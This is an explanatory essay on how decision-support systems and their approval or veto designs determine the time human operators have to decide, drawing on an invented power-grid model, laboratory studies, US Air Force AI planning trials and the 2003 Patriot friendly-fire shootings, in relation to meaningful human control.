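# How algorithms set the time humans have to decide, and what this means for meaningful human control

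## What sets the time a human has to decide

Many computer systems propose actions to a person who makes the final decision, often before a deadline. For example, a program may alert an operator in an electricity grid's control room that a high-voltage line is carrying more current than it safely can. Her screen shows three remedies: start a reserve power plant, reroute current over other lines, or cut off some customers. If she does nothing, the line shuts itself down and its load shifts to neighbouring lines. Each remedy works only if she orders it early enough to prevent this. The plant takes a while to start, so she loses that option first, but she can disconnect customers until shortly before the shutdown.

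How long she has depends partly on physics, such as how fast the line heats up. It also depends on the program's designers, who chose which remedies appear on the screen, how early the warning comes, and whether the program waits for her answer or goes ahead if she stays silent. The same questions come up in air defence, airliner cockpits, automated cars, nuclear warning and military targeting, and now with AI agents that ask a user for permission before running a command. Some of these systems use machine learning, though several of the best-documented ones do not. How a program arrives at its proposals matters little for the timing.

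The *decision window* runs from when an offer reaches the human until the human's choice can no longer change the outcome. The *time needed* is how long a person needs to notice the offer, understand the situation and weigh the alternatives. An *alternative* is an action the human could still order, whether or not the algorithm shows it. For example, a reserve plant that the program leaves off the screen is still an alternative if the operator could phone the plant and have it started. The *default* is what happens if the human does nothing.

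A *decision-support system* advises a human who formally makes the decision. In an *approval design*, the system acts only if the human agrees. In a *veto design*, it acts unless the human stops it in time. The two can show the operator almost identical screens, but if the operator is on the phone and doesn't respond to a proposal, the system acts in a veto design and does not in an approval design.

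### The ten levels of automation

Engineers have long sorted such arrangements by a list of ten levels. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the short form that most people know, the levels run like this:

1. The computer gives no help; the human decides and does everything.
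2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the set down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a restricted time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts by itself and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts by itself and informs the human only on request.
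9. The computer acts by itself and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and does everything and ignores the human.

Only levels 2 to 6 bear on decision time, since from level 7 on the human learns of the action too late to prevent it. At level 2 the operator has the most options to choose from and the most to read. At level 3 she has less to read because the computer has already discarded some options, and she may not know which. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) doubt that this counts as a low level of automation. They ask who holds the power if a computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they were. At level 4 the operator is asked only for a yes or no, and if she wants a different action she has to come up with it from her own knowledge.

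The step from level 4 to level 5 changes who carries out the action. At level 5, the approval design, one click is enough to start the suggested action, while any other course still takes work. Level 6, the veto design, changes the default, so a person who is distracted, unsure or still reading has in effect agreed. At least for someone short of time, the step from 5 to 6 is a much bigger change than the step from 2 to 3, although the list shows each as a single step.

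Johnson and colleagues point out that the list was originally a three-page table, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the familiar condensed version in 2000. The condensed version omits some of the original content. Its level 6 allows the human "a restricted time to veto", whereas in the excerpt that Johnson and colleagues adapted from the 1978 table, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". A two-second countdown would satisfy the newer wording but would be hard to reconcile with the older one. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that their excerpt lists no stop function among the human's tasks, even though it refers to the human stopping the computer.

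Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル*, a Japanese introduction to the levels of automation, adds a level 6.5 between the veto level and level 7 because research he and colleagues published in 1998 found that an important level was missing there. A system between those two levels could announce an action and carry it out at once, so that the human knows in advance but has zero time to veto it.

Researchers still use the list of ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorts programs for exploring data by level and finds examples of only five. One program in the review proposes merging or splitting sets of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline, but its level does not specify how much time. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the single scale "mind-limiting" and proposes measuring automation and human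 control separately, so that a designer can aim for a lot of both.

Sheridan and Verplank did limit their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. The table sets out design options without accounting for time, which has to be added to determine whether a person has long enough to decide.

### A model of the decision window

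The model that follows is this reference's own. It is deliberately crude, and it covers one person who answers one offer.

The offer arrives at time 0. Each alternative to the default has a latest moment at which the human can still order it; call this moment *L*. The default itself needs no order. Two periods then follow from the list of latest moments:

- The *full-choice period* lasts until the earliest *L*. During it, every alternative is still open.
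- The decision window lasts until the latest *L*. Up to that point the human can still change something, though perhaps only by ordering the one alternative that is left.

Against these stands the time needed. It consists of an orientation time *o*, which the person spends once on noticing the offer and understanding the situation, and an evaluation time *e* for each action she weighs. For *n* actions:

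time needed = *o* + *n* × *e*

If she needs no longer than the full-choice period, she can compare every option and order the one she likes best. If she needs longer but finishes within the decision window, some of the options she compared will have lapsed, possibly including the one she likes best. If she needs longer than the decision window, she gets the default while she is still deciding.

Suppose the program hides one alternative and the operator, who relies on the screen, does not think of it herself. Its deadline then drops out of her list of latest moments. Removing an item can never raise a list's maximum, so hiding an alternative can never lengthen the decision window, and may well shorten it if that alternative stayed open longest. Removing an item can raise the minimum, however, so hiding the alternative with the earliest deadline lengthens the full-choice period for the rest.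 The time needed also falls by one *e*. A shorter list can therefore allow her an honest comparison that a complete list would not have, but she never considers the hidden action.

This works only on someone who depends on the screen. An experienced operator who knows about the reserve plant will still spend her six minutes considering it, and may spend more wondering why the program left it out.

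In a veto design, the decision window can also depend on the length of the veto timer. When the timer runs out, the system acts. If that action rules out the others, the window closes then, even if events would have left the human much longer to decide. The timer cannot extend the window past the last *L*.

Finally, the time a human has depends on when the program makes the offer. If it makes the same offer *d* minutes sooner, every latest moment is *d* minutes further away, so both periods grow by *d* minutes, while the time needed stays the same.

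### The power line in numbers

Invented numbers for the control-room example show how these quantities interact. The operator must order the reserve plant by minute 15, rerouting by minute 25 and customer disconnections by minute 40. She needs 8 minutes to orient herself and 6 minutes to evaluate each remedy.

With all three remedies on the screen, the operator needs 8 + 3 × 6 = 26 minutes. The reserve plant lapses at minute 15 and rerouting at minute 25. Because she takes the time to consider the full list carefully, the only remedy left when she finishes is the harshest one, cutting people off.

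She could be less methodical, but then even the order of the list matters. If she evaluates the reserve plant first, she finishes at minute 14 and has one minute to order it, without having looked at anything else. If it is last on the screen and she works from top to bottom, she doesn't reach it in time.

Suppose instead that the program leaves out the reserve plant. She then needs 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 minutes to compare the two remaining remedies, and both stay open until minute 25, so she has five minutes to spare. Leaving out the disconnection of customers saves the same six minutes but doesn't help, because the option to use the reserve plant still lapses at minute 15, before she finishes, and her decision window shrinks from 40 minutes to 25.

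Now suppose the program recommends only rerouting. Checking one recommendation takes 8 + 6 = 14 minutes. An approval design leaves her ample time, since she can agree at any point up to minute 25. A veto design with a 10-minute timer does not leave her enough. The program reroutes the current at minute 10, four minutes before she can finish checking and 15 minutes before the current requires a decision.

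If the program warns her 12 minutes earlier, the three latest moments become 27, 37 and 52 minutes. She still needs 26 minutes for the full comparison, so she can now finish it with one minute left.

| What the program does | Time needed | Everything shown stays open until | Some choice remains until | Enough time to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all three remedies | 26 | 15 | 40 | No |
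| Hides the reserve plant | 20 | 25 | 40 | Yes |
| Hides the disconnection of customers | 20 | 15 | 25 | No |
| Recommends rerouting, waits for approval | 14 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Recommends rerouting, acts after 10 minutes | 14 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Shows all three remedies 12 minutes earlier | 26 | 27 | 52 | Yes |

*All times in minutes after the offer, for an operator who relies on the screen.*

The operator can get around the veto timer by stopping the program at minute 9 to keep the matter open, even if she has understood nothing yet. If the program still lets her order rerouting after the veto, she again has until minute 25 to decide. Whether operators would do this depends on the consequences of a veto. The tactic is not much use if a veto is final, or if the employer treats every veto as a mistake to explain.

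The model is simplified in several ways. An experienced operator may recognise a bad option in seconds, and two similar options take longer to tell apart than two different ones, but the model uses a fixed rate of evaluation. Time pressure usually makes judgement worse by degrees, while in the model time is either sufficient or not. An earlier warning depends on an earlier forecast, and a program that warns 12 minutes sooner may also raise more false alarms, each of which takes up the operator's attention. The model also leaves out combinations of remedies, as well as who wrote the list and why.

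Most importantly, people often do not use the time they need. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses several mechanisms behind it, drawing mainly on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Under a tight deadline, people tend to rely on fast, largely automatic judgement instead of slower analysis. They build their story from the information in front of them and treat what is absent as if it did not exist, so they may overlook any remedy the screen omits. The machine's suggestion also anchors their later estimates, which stay close to it. Operators have a self-interested reason to follow the system too, because they take the blame if an override goes wrong but can blame the system if they follow it. Laboratory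 experiments have tested how strong the bias is and when it appears.

In the model, automation bias may hide the fact that a decision window is too short. Rather than miss deadlines or complain, an operator may agree after two minutes every time, leaving a log full of approvals.

### What the human is there to do

*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that humans have real influence over what a system does and responsibility for it, beyond a formal power to approve. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, began pressing in 2013 for international law to require such control over each individual attack. The word "meaningful" distinguished real control from perfunctory control.

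Time was part of the idea of meaningful human control early on. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) cites a 2016 paper in which Heather Roff and Richard Moyes called for "timely human action and a potential for timely intervention". Nobody attached a number to "timely", and it is hard to see how one number could have covered all weapons.

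In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly, using two conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), co-authored by van den Hoven, restates them. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. In their comparison, a thermometer's mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity, and the system's behaviour should likewise change when the relevant people's reasons change. Under the *tracing* condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does, what it can do and what effects it may have back to at least one person, among those who design it or interact with it, who properly understands it in both technical and moral terms.

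The 10-minute veto shows how a time limit can make tracking fail, although neither condition mentions time. If a storm were approaching the other lines, the operator would have an excellent reason to reject rerouting, but she would not discover it until minute 14. The program reroutes at minute 10 whether or not the storm is coming, so its behaviour does not vary with her reasons and it fails the tracking condition with respect to her.

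A defender of the system could reply, however, that the relevant reasons need not be those of the person at the screen. If the engineers foresaw storms and programmed the system never to shift current towards one, the system tracks their reasons. Tracing is easier still to satisfy, since it requires only that at least one person understand the system, and a designer qualifies. On this reading, a system can be under meaningful human control while the person at the screen controls nothing, provided that other people have exercised *prior control*. Prior control consists of human decisions taken before the deadline arises, such as limits on what a system may propose or do.

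The reply is fair, but it affects who should be blamed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the responsibility people assign to a human should match that human's ability and authority to control the system. An operator who needs 14 minutes and gets 10 has the authority to stop the rerouting but not the ability to know whether she should. If the engineers were in control, they or the company that set the timer should answer for the result.

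Amoroso and Tamburrini instead start from the human's purpose. In earlier work on autonomous weapons, they named three roles for the human, which Amoroso and colleagues extend to decision-support systems. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human catches errors the machine misses, before they do harm. As an *accountability attractor*, the human is someone the law can hold responsible. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that decisions about people's lives are made by a being capable of moral judgement.

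Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision-support systems can fail to meet these demands even though a human always takes the final decision, because time pressure, too much information and the incentives of a hierarchy often rule out any real check. The human presence is then a façade. They therefore ask that decision-makers be able to verify what the system has reportedly detected, form an informed judgement about its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter its advice. Each task takes minutes and, in the model, adds to the time needed.

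The three roles depend on time to different degrees. The fail-safe role is the first to fail, because an operator with too little time catches only glaring errors. The accountability role can survive quite well, because her name is still on the log. An organisation that shortens the window without changing the formal procedure can therefore still blame her for mistakes she can no longer prevent.

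People disagree about how useful the concept of meaningful human control is. Calvert reports wide agreement that autonomous systems should be under such control but very little on how to put this into practice, and says interpretations diverged as the term spread from weapons to cars and surgery. Comparing the time needed to decide with the time available does not settle the disagreement, because enough time is at most a necessary condition for the person at the screen to be in control. Someone with a full hour but no relevant information and no power to order anything else is not in control. Whether there is enough time is easier to check than most of the other conditions, though, because time can be measured with a stopwatch.

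### Two sources of time scarcity

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why humans have too little time to decide. In *inherent time scarcity*, events set the deadline. Their example is a nuclear missile, which typically hits its target less than 30 minutes after launch. In *induced time scarcity*, the deadline comes from the pace of the machine or the demands of the organisation. Their example is the reported use of AI-generated target lists in Gaza, where, according to press investigations, superiors expected analysts to keep up with the machine's output.

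The grid operator faces both kinds of time scarcity. The latest moments for the three remedies are inherent, since they follow from how lines heat up and how plants start. The 10-minute veto timer is induced, because a person chose its length. Induced scarcity can also arise without a timer, from sheer volume. If the program sends a new recommendation every 7 minutes and each takes 14 minutes to check, an operator who checks properly gets through half of them. If her employer expects an answer to every one, she has 7 minutes for each, which is less than she needs just to understand the situation, even though no single line has become more urgent.

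The distinction matters because an organisation can choose to remove an induced deadline by lengthening the timer, hiring a second operator or accepting that some recommendations go unanswered. These changes may cost money or reduce output, and managers under pressure will often find that too great a sacrifice, but no physical constraint prevents them.

The line between the two kinds is least clear in armed conflict. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, assumes that commanders will have to decide "at shrinking timescales" and proposes AI that helps to develop and compare courses of action quickly. It takes the tempo as given, while Amoroso and colleagues treat it as the product of a race that states could and should slow down. Both descriptions seem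 right, but for different parties. For an officer whose opponent acts within minutes, the deadline is as real as a missile's flight time. For the two states together it is induced, because they could agree on a slower pace, though neither can bring that about alone.

When a deadline is inherent, a faster machine can leave a person more time to decide by making its offer sooner. Amoroso and colleagues are sceptical of this approach in nuclear warning, because a person has to verify the machine's finding before acting on it, which may use up the time saved. In the power line example, the warning that came 12 minutes earlier left the operator one minute to spare. If she needs two more minutes to check that the line is overloaded and the sensor is not at fault, the time needed rises to 28 minutes. The reserve plant lapses at minute 27, so she is again too late to compare all three.

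## Laboratory tests of lists, recommendations and time pressure

In the power-line model, a person works through a list of options at a steady rate, so a shorter list saves time. Researchers have tested parts of this by timing people as they choose from a plain list, from a list with a recommendation, or under a deadline. Most tested students or online volunteers, who are easy to recruit but have never done the job in question. A few tested pilots, doctors or military officers.

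### Redirecting a missile in flight

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect after launch. A single strike could involve up to 128 of them. If a new target appears, such as an air-defence launcher that has just started transmitting, the controller has to pick a missile in flight and redirect it while it can still reach the target.

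In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested two designs for the controller's screen, using printed sheets instead of a working program. Each sheet had a row for every missile and a column for every target. Cells for pairings that could not work were blank, and each of the others showed how many minutes the controller had left to order that redirection. In their sample sheet, three of the four missiles could still reach the new target, with 10, 9 and 6 minutes left. In the model's terms, the full-choice period was 6 minutes and the decision window was 10.

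The other design added a circle beside each candidate, white for a poor fit and solid black for the best. A fixed formula, with no machine learning, calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long the missile could keep circling.

The participants were 64 students at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz that six others failed. Each made one choice with the circles and one without, while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. Half of the students had intelligence that the formula could not take into account, so it recommended the wrong missile. Cummings and Guerlain give the example of a forecast that another target will soon appear.

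The students chose significantly faster with the circles. Cummings and Guerlain published no average times, so the saving in seconds is unknown. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs overall, but students given a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than students given a right one. On average they took no longer to choose, although the conflict between the intelligence and the black circle was a good reason to look longer.

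This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to consider, so their problem may have been harder even without the circles. Cummings and Guerlain write that the accuracy results do not establish cause and effect. The minutes on a printed sheet do not count down, so the experiment provides little evidence about deadlines.

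Nobody had yet operated the new missile, so there were no experts to test. Cummings and Guerlain kept the filter but dropped the circles in their next, more realistic prototype. The filter saves time by removing missiles without enough fuel to reach the target, which the controller could not have used anyway. The circles leave every alternative on the sheet but let the controller stop comparing them sooner, which is safe only if the formula takes everything relevant into account.

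Pilots have shown a similar pattern. Cummings and Guerlain cite a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots computer advice on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Compared with colleagues who had no advice, these pilots did better when the advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot.

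### How choosing time grows with the number of options

How much time a shorter list saves depends on how people choose. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Edmund Hick and Ray Hyman, working separately, timed people who had to give the right response to one of several signals. For practised responses to *n* equally likely signals, the time follows what is now called the Hick-Hyman law:

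choice time = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n*)

Here *a* is the time that does not depend on the number of options, and *b* is the extra time each time that number doubles, often around 0.15 seconds. Going from two options to four therefore adds as much time as going from four to eight. For an operator who has practised until each alarm calls up one known action, having six buttons instead of two adds about a quarter of a second, so hiding options from her saves almost no time.

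Deliberate comparison is much slower, and the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, as in the model. It grows faster if a person compares every option with every other, since three options make three pairs and six make 15.

Experts often don't compare options. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made on the job. The commanders typically recognised the kind of fire, thought of one action, imagined how it would play out and ordered it unless they saw a problem, in which case they considered another. For such experts, *n* in the model is the number of actions they consider until they find one that works, often just one. The length of the list then hardly matters, but which action comes to mind first matters a lot, and a recommendation on the screen may well determine that.

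In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) varied the number of options people had under a strict time limit. Each of 274 online volunteers watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Towards the end of each video, a sound announced a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, buttons for six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing at once, and the volunteer had seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the volunteer's group, six, four, two or one of the buttons worked, and any others were greyed out as if an AI had advised against them. In the nine videos that counted towards accuracy, the simulated AI never greyed out the one action that would save the drone.

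Volunteers with a single working button were faster than the others, and also more accurate, since their button was always the right one. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in time between two, four and six working buttons. Their statistical estimates imply about 2.9 seconds for the ninth video with one button and 3.5 to 3.6 seconds with two, four or six, so time did not grow in proportion to the number of options. However, the ten seconds of warning probably let many volunteers settle on an action before the buttons appeared. If so, the recorded times mostly reflect how long they took to find the matching button.

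The volunteers with one button also felt less autonomous than those with a choice and found the task less meaningful. Both gaps widened over the session, but the two groups' motivation did not differ measurably. Among the volunteers with a choice, those who felt more autonomous chose more accurately, but this is only a correlation.

Greying out a button restricts a volunteer more than leaving an action off the screen, because with only one working button she could only press it or do nothing. If the AI had been wrong, she could not have corrected it, however much time she had.

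### Time pressure and the use of automated help

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked whether people rely on a program more when time runs short. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or press a button to have the program produce a complete plan. The program used simple rules, and its plans always met the hard constraints, such as the type of warhead, but were usually not the best possible.

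Each participant did the task twice, once without interruption. In the other round, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities of the missions and left 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of using the program were twice as high in that round (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of the plans nor the sequences of clicks that Boussemart and colleagues used to identify people's strategies differed significantly between the rounds.

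With only 16 people, a moderate change in strategy could easily have gone undetected. The new orders also created a second planning problem as well as shortening the time, so some of the extra calls may have come from having two plans to make.

In interviews afterwards, several participants said they should have used the program after the new orders, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others had refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and expected to do better by hand, and they seemed to struggle most when the priorities changed. The participant with the best score in the disrupted round trusted the program, took its plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. An experienced US Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights by computer, also considered the program's plans good enough.

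Improving a ready-made plan is a sensible way to use 90 seconds, since the person evaluates one option and can use the remaining time to correct it. It was fairly safe here because the designers had prevented the program from proposing any plan that broke a hard constraint, which is a small example of prior control.

The timing of advice also matters. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, summarise three experiments on non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task and found that people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice only after people had made a first choice, and found that people with more time were more likely to change their minds and accept it. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was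 the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the advice came before their first choice rather than after it. Designers who want an independent human judgement therefore have a reason to delay the advice, but delaying it takes time that the person may not have.

### Operators who could ask for more time

The deadlines in the power-line example were fixed. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe an experiment in which people could ask to move their deadlines. Each of the 12 participants supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a series of targets, each within a set period. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer account by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), reports that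 nine of the 12 were Air Force officers or officer trainees. None had real experience with military drones.

There were four versions of the screen, none of which used machine learning, and three people worked with each:

- a table of times and tasks;
- a coloured timeline with the same information;
- the timeline with future bottlenecks highlighted, where several drones would need attention at once, and a recommendation to delay particular targets;
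- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator could veto during a countdown of up to 30 seconds.

In every version, the operator could ask for a target's deadline to be moved. Approval was almost certain if the operator asked 15 minutes before the deadline, and impossible just before it. An approved request gave the operator 30 extra seconds or somewhat more.

In a half-hour session with seven unexpected events, all four groups did about equally well. With 13 events, the group with the highlighted bottlenecks did worst and requested the most delays, though the difference in requests was only marginally significant. Mitchell and colleagues saw operators repeatedly request the same delay while other drones waited, often until the last possible moment. The operators rarely considered that moving one deadline would change when the drone arrived at its later targets. The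 group with the plain table requested delays only for deadlines they were about to miss, and their scores were average.

Late requests for more time were not worthwhile, as a rough calculation shows. If the chance of approval falls evenly from 100 per cent at 15 minutes before the deadline to zero at the deadline, it is about 13 per cent with two minutes left. A request for 30 more seconds at that point gains 4 seconds on average. Making the request and watching the message window for an answer could easily take longer than that.

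The experiment can't show that operators would have done better without the power to extend deadlines, because every group had it. The groups were also tiny. Cummings and Mitchell write that the group with the highlighted bottlenecks scored lower than all the others in the busy session, but in the longer account only its difference from the automatic-firing group is statistically significant. Their explanation rests largely on watching people work, but it is plausible. It also exposes a flaw in the model, which assumes that asking for an extension takes no time and therefore always helps.

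Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long the drones waited for attention. In the busy session, 72 per cent of the waiting time came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. Only 11 per cent came from operators who knew about a problem but were busy with another drone. In the model, noticing is part of the orientation time. A shorter list of options would not reduce this delay, because it occurs before the operator knows there is a decision to make.

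The automatic-firing group had the best scores overall. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless saw signs of automation bias, because members of this group let drones destroy targets that a message had removed from the list. All the groups together made eight such errors, seven of them in the busy session. The group with the plain table, which had to fire by hand, also made more of them than the two middle groups. None of the differences between groups was significant. Overload explains the errors about as well as automation bias does.

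### Doctors with two minutes

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from six US health systems, mostly surgeons and emergency doctors, on 12 simulated cases of serious injury. In each case, the clinicians listened to a spoken report that lasted about 90 seconds on average, and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or certain other interventions. In some cases they had no computer support. In others, a display collected the key findings during the report, a feature the researchers call information synthesis. In the rest, the same display also showed risk scores and recommendations after the report ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the simulated AI's recommendations wrong.

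The clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. Information alone did not significantly improve the odds, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the experiment does not show which is better. Neither kind made the clinicians measurably slower.

Unlike the students in the missile experiment, the clinicians were not significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. They knew the field, and the researchers had warned them that the system could make mistakes. But many had hardly used the recommendations. In about half of all decisions, they gave a first answer after hearing only the pre-arrival information and the vital signs, and they changed that answer in only 11 per cent of cases. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the system had a recommendation, they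 moved on before it appeared. They ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions. This pattern is close to what Klein found among fire commanders.

It also makes the main result harder to interpret. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet final answers that clinicians chose before then were right 64 per cent of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in those with information alone. Part of the gap arises because wrong early answers that clinicians later corrected are not counted. But only 15 decisions changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, too few to explain the whole gap. Some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may be due to chance or to easier cases.

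The recommendation came last so that it could take all the findings into account. An earlier one would have reached more clinicians before they made up their minds, but it would have relied on less information and, judging by the earlier experiments, anchored them more strongly. Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, while twelve had ignored them. An emergency doctor valued even a wrong recommendation because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon in training said they might be afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency, and others worried about the legal consequences of doing so. An online experiment removes that pressure, so it may underestimate how often doctors would defer to the AI in a hospital.

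### The US Air Force trials

The US Air Force has tested AI programs that draw up courses of action, which are plans for carrying out a commander's intent, such as which route a bomber takes and which forces support it. In 2025 it ran three trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military operators worked with software that came mostly from companies. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, gave the main results in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*. Average decision time fell to a seventh in the first trial, and in the second the machines produced 30 times as many recommendations as people working alone.

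According to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people in the third trial typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI programs took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the plans from the best of several programs were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover the kind of scenario used, which put the human planners at a disadvantage.

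These times are for producing plans. A person who has the final say must also check them, which can quickly become impossible. In the second trial, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so in practice the program has to narrow the list first.

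Frost argues that the programs let battle managers consider more options faster, and she may well be right when the list is short and the plans are good. The time saved depends on how long it takes to check each plan. If an officer needs five minutes per plan, comparing three takes 15 minutes, which uses up most of the time saved. He may still end up with a better plan than the one he would have made himself in 19 minutes, which would also have needed checking. If he skips the check, he saves that time but accepts the program's error rate. At 97 per cent viability, about one plan in 33 is not viable. In the second trial, one program's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, although the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

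The Air Force held a larger follow-up in May 2026. While the analysis was still under way, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Officers may have decided faster because they compared good plans more quickly or because they stopped checking the plans. To tell which, the Air Force would have to put some bad plans in the list and count how many the officers catch.

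## The Patriot air-defence shootings of 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews twice shot down friendly aircraft with Patriot, a system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. They first hit a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that war, and that the other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles.

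Patriot's computer identified objects by comparing their flight with criteria that people had programmed into it. The shootings therefore involved older automation without machine learning.

### Two modes with different defaults

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two operators watch a screen. The radar tracks each object in the air, and the computer classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other type, and displays the matching symbol. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

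Semi-automatic mode is an approval design, so a real missile would get through if both operators were distracted. Automatic mode is a veto design, so the same distraction would let Patriot fire on a friendly jet that it had misclassified as a missile. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, so their decision window extends a little past the launch.

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the air is more crowded and radar tracks are harder to interpret. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use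 the mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step and crews switched to automatic mode. The Army became convinced that automatic operation worked, but *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that the evidence was shaky. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the success rate below 9 per cent. After the war, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

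### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first shooting. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery.

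The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Royal Air Force board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery then sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification system, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation,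 meaning that the battery was working on its own, regardless of its computer's mode.

The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired. The rules of engagement allowed this in self-defence. US Central Command's investigation also found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew could have waited, and the Ministry concludes that Patriot would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A little more time would have given the crew the missing information without a better radio or a call to headquarters. The model of the decision window does not account for information that arrives during the wait, because it treats time only as time to think about a fixed situation.

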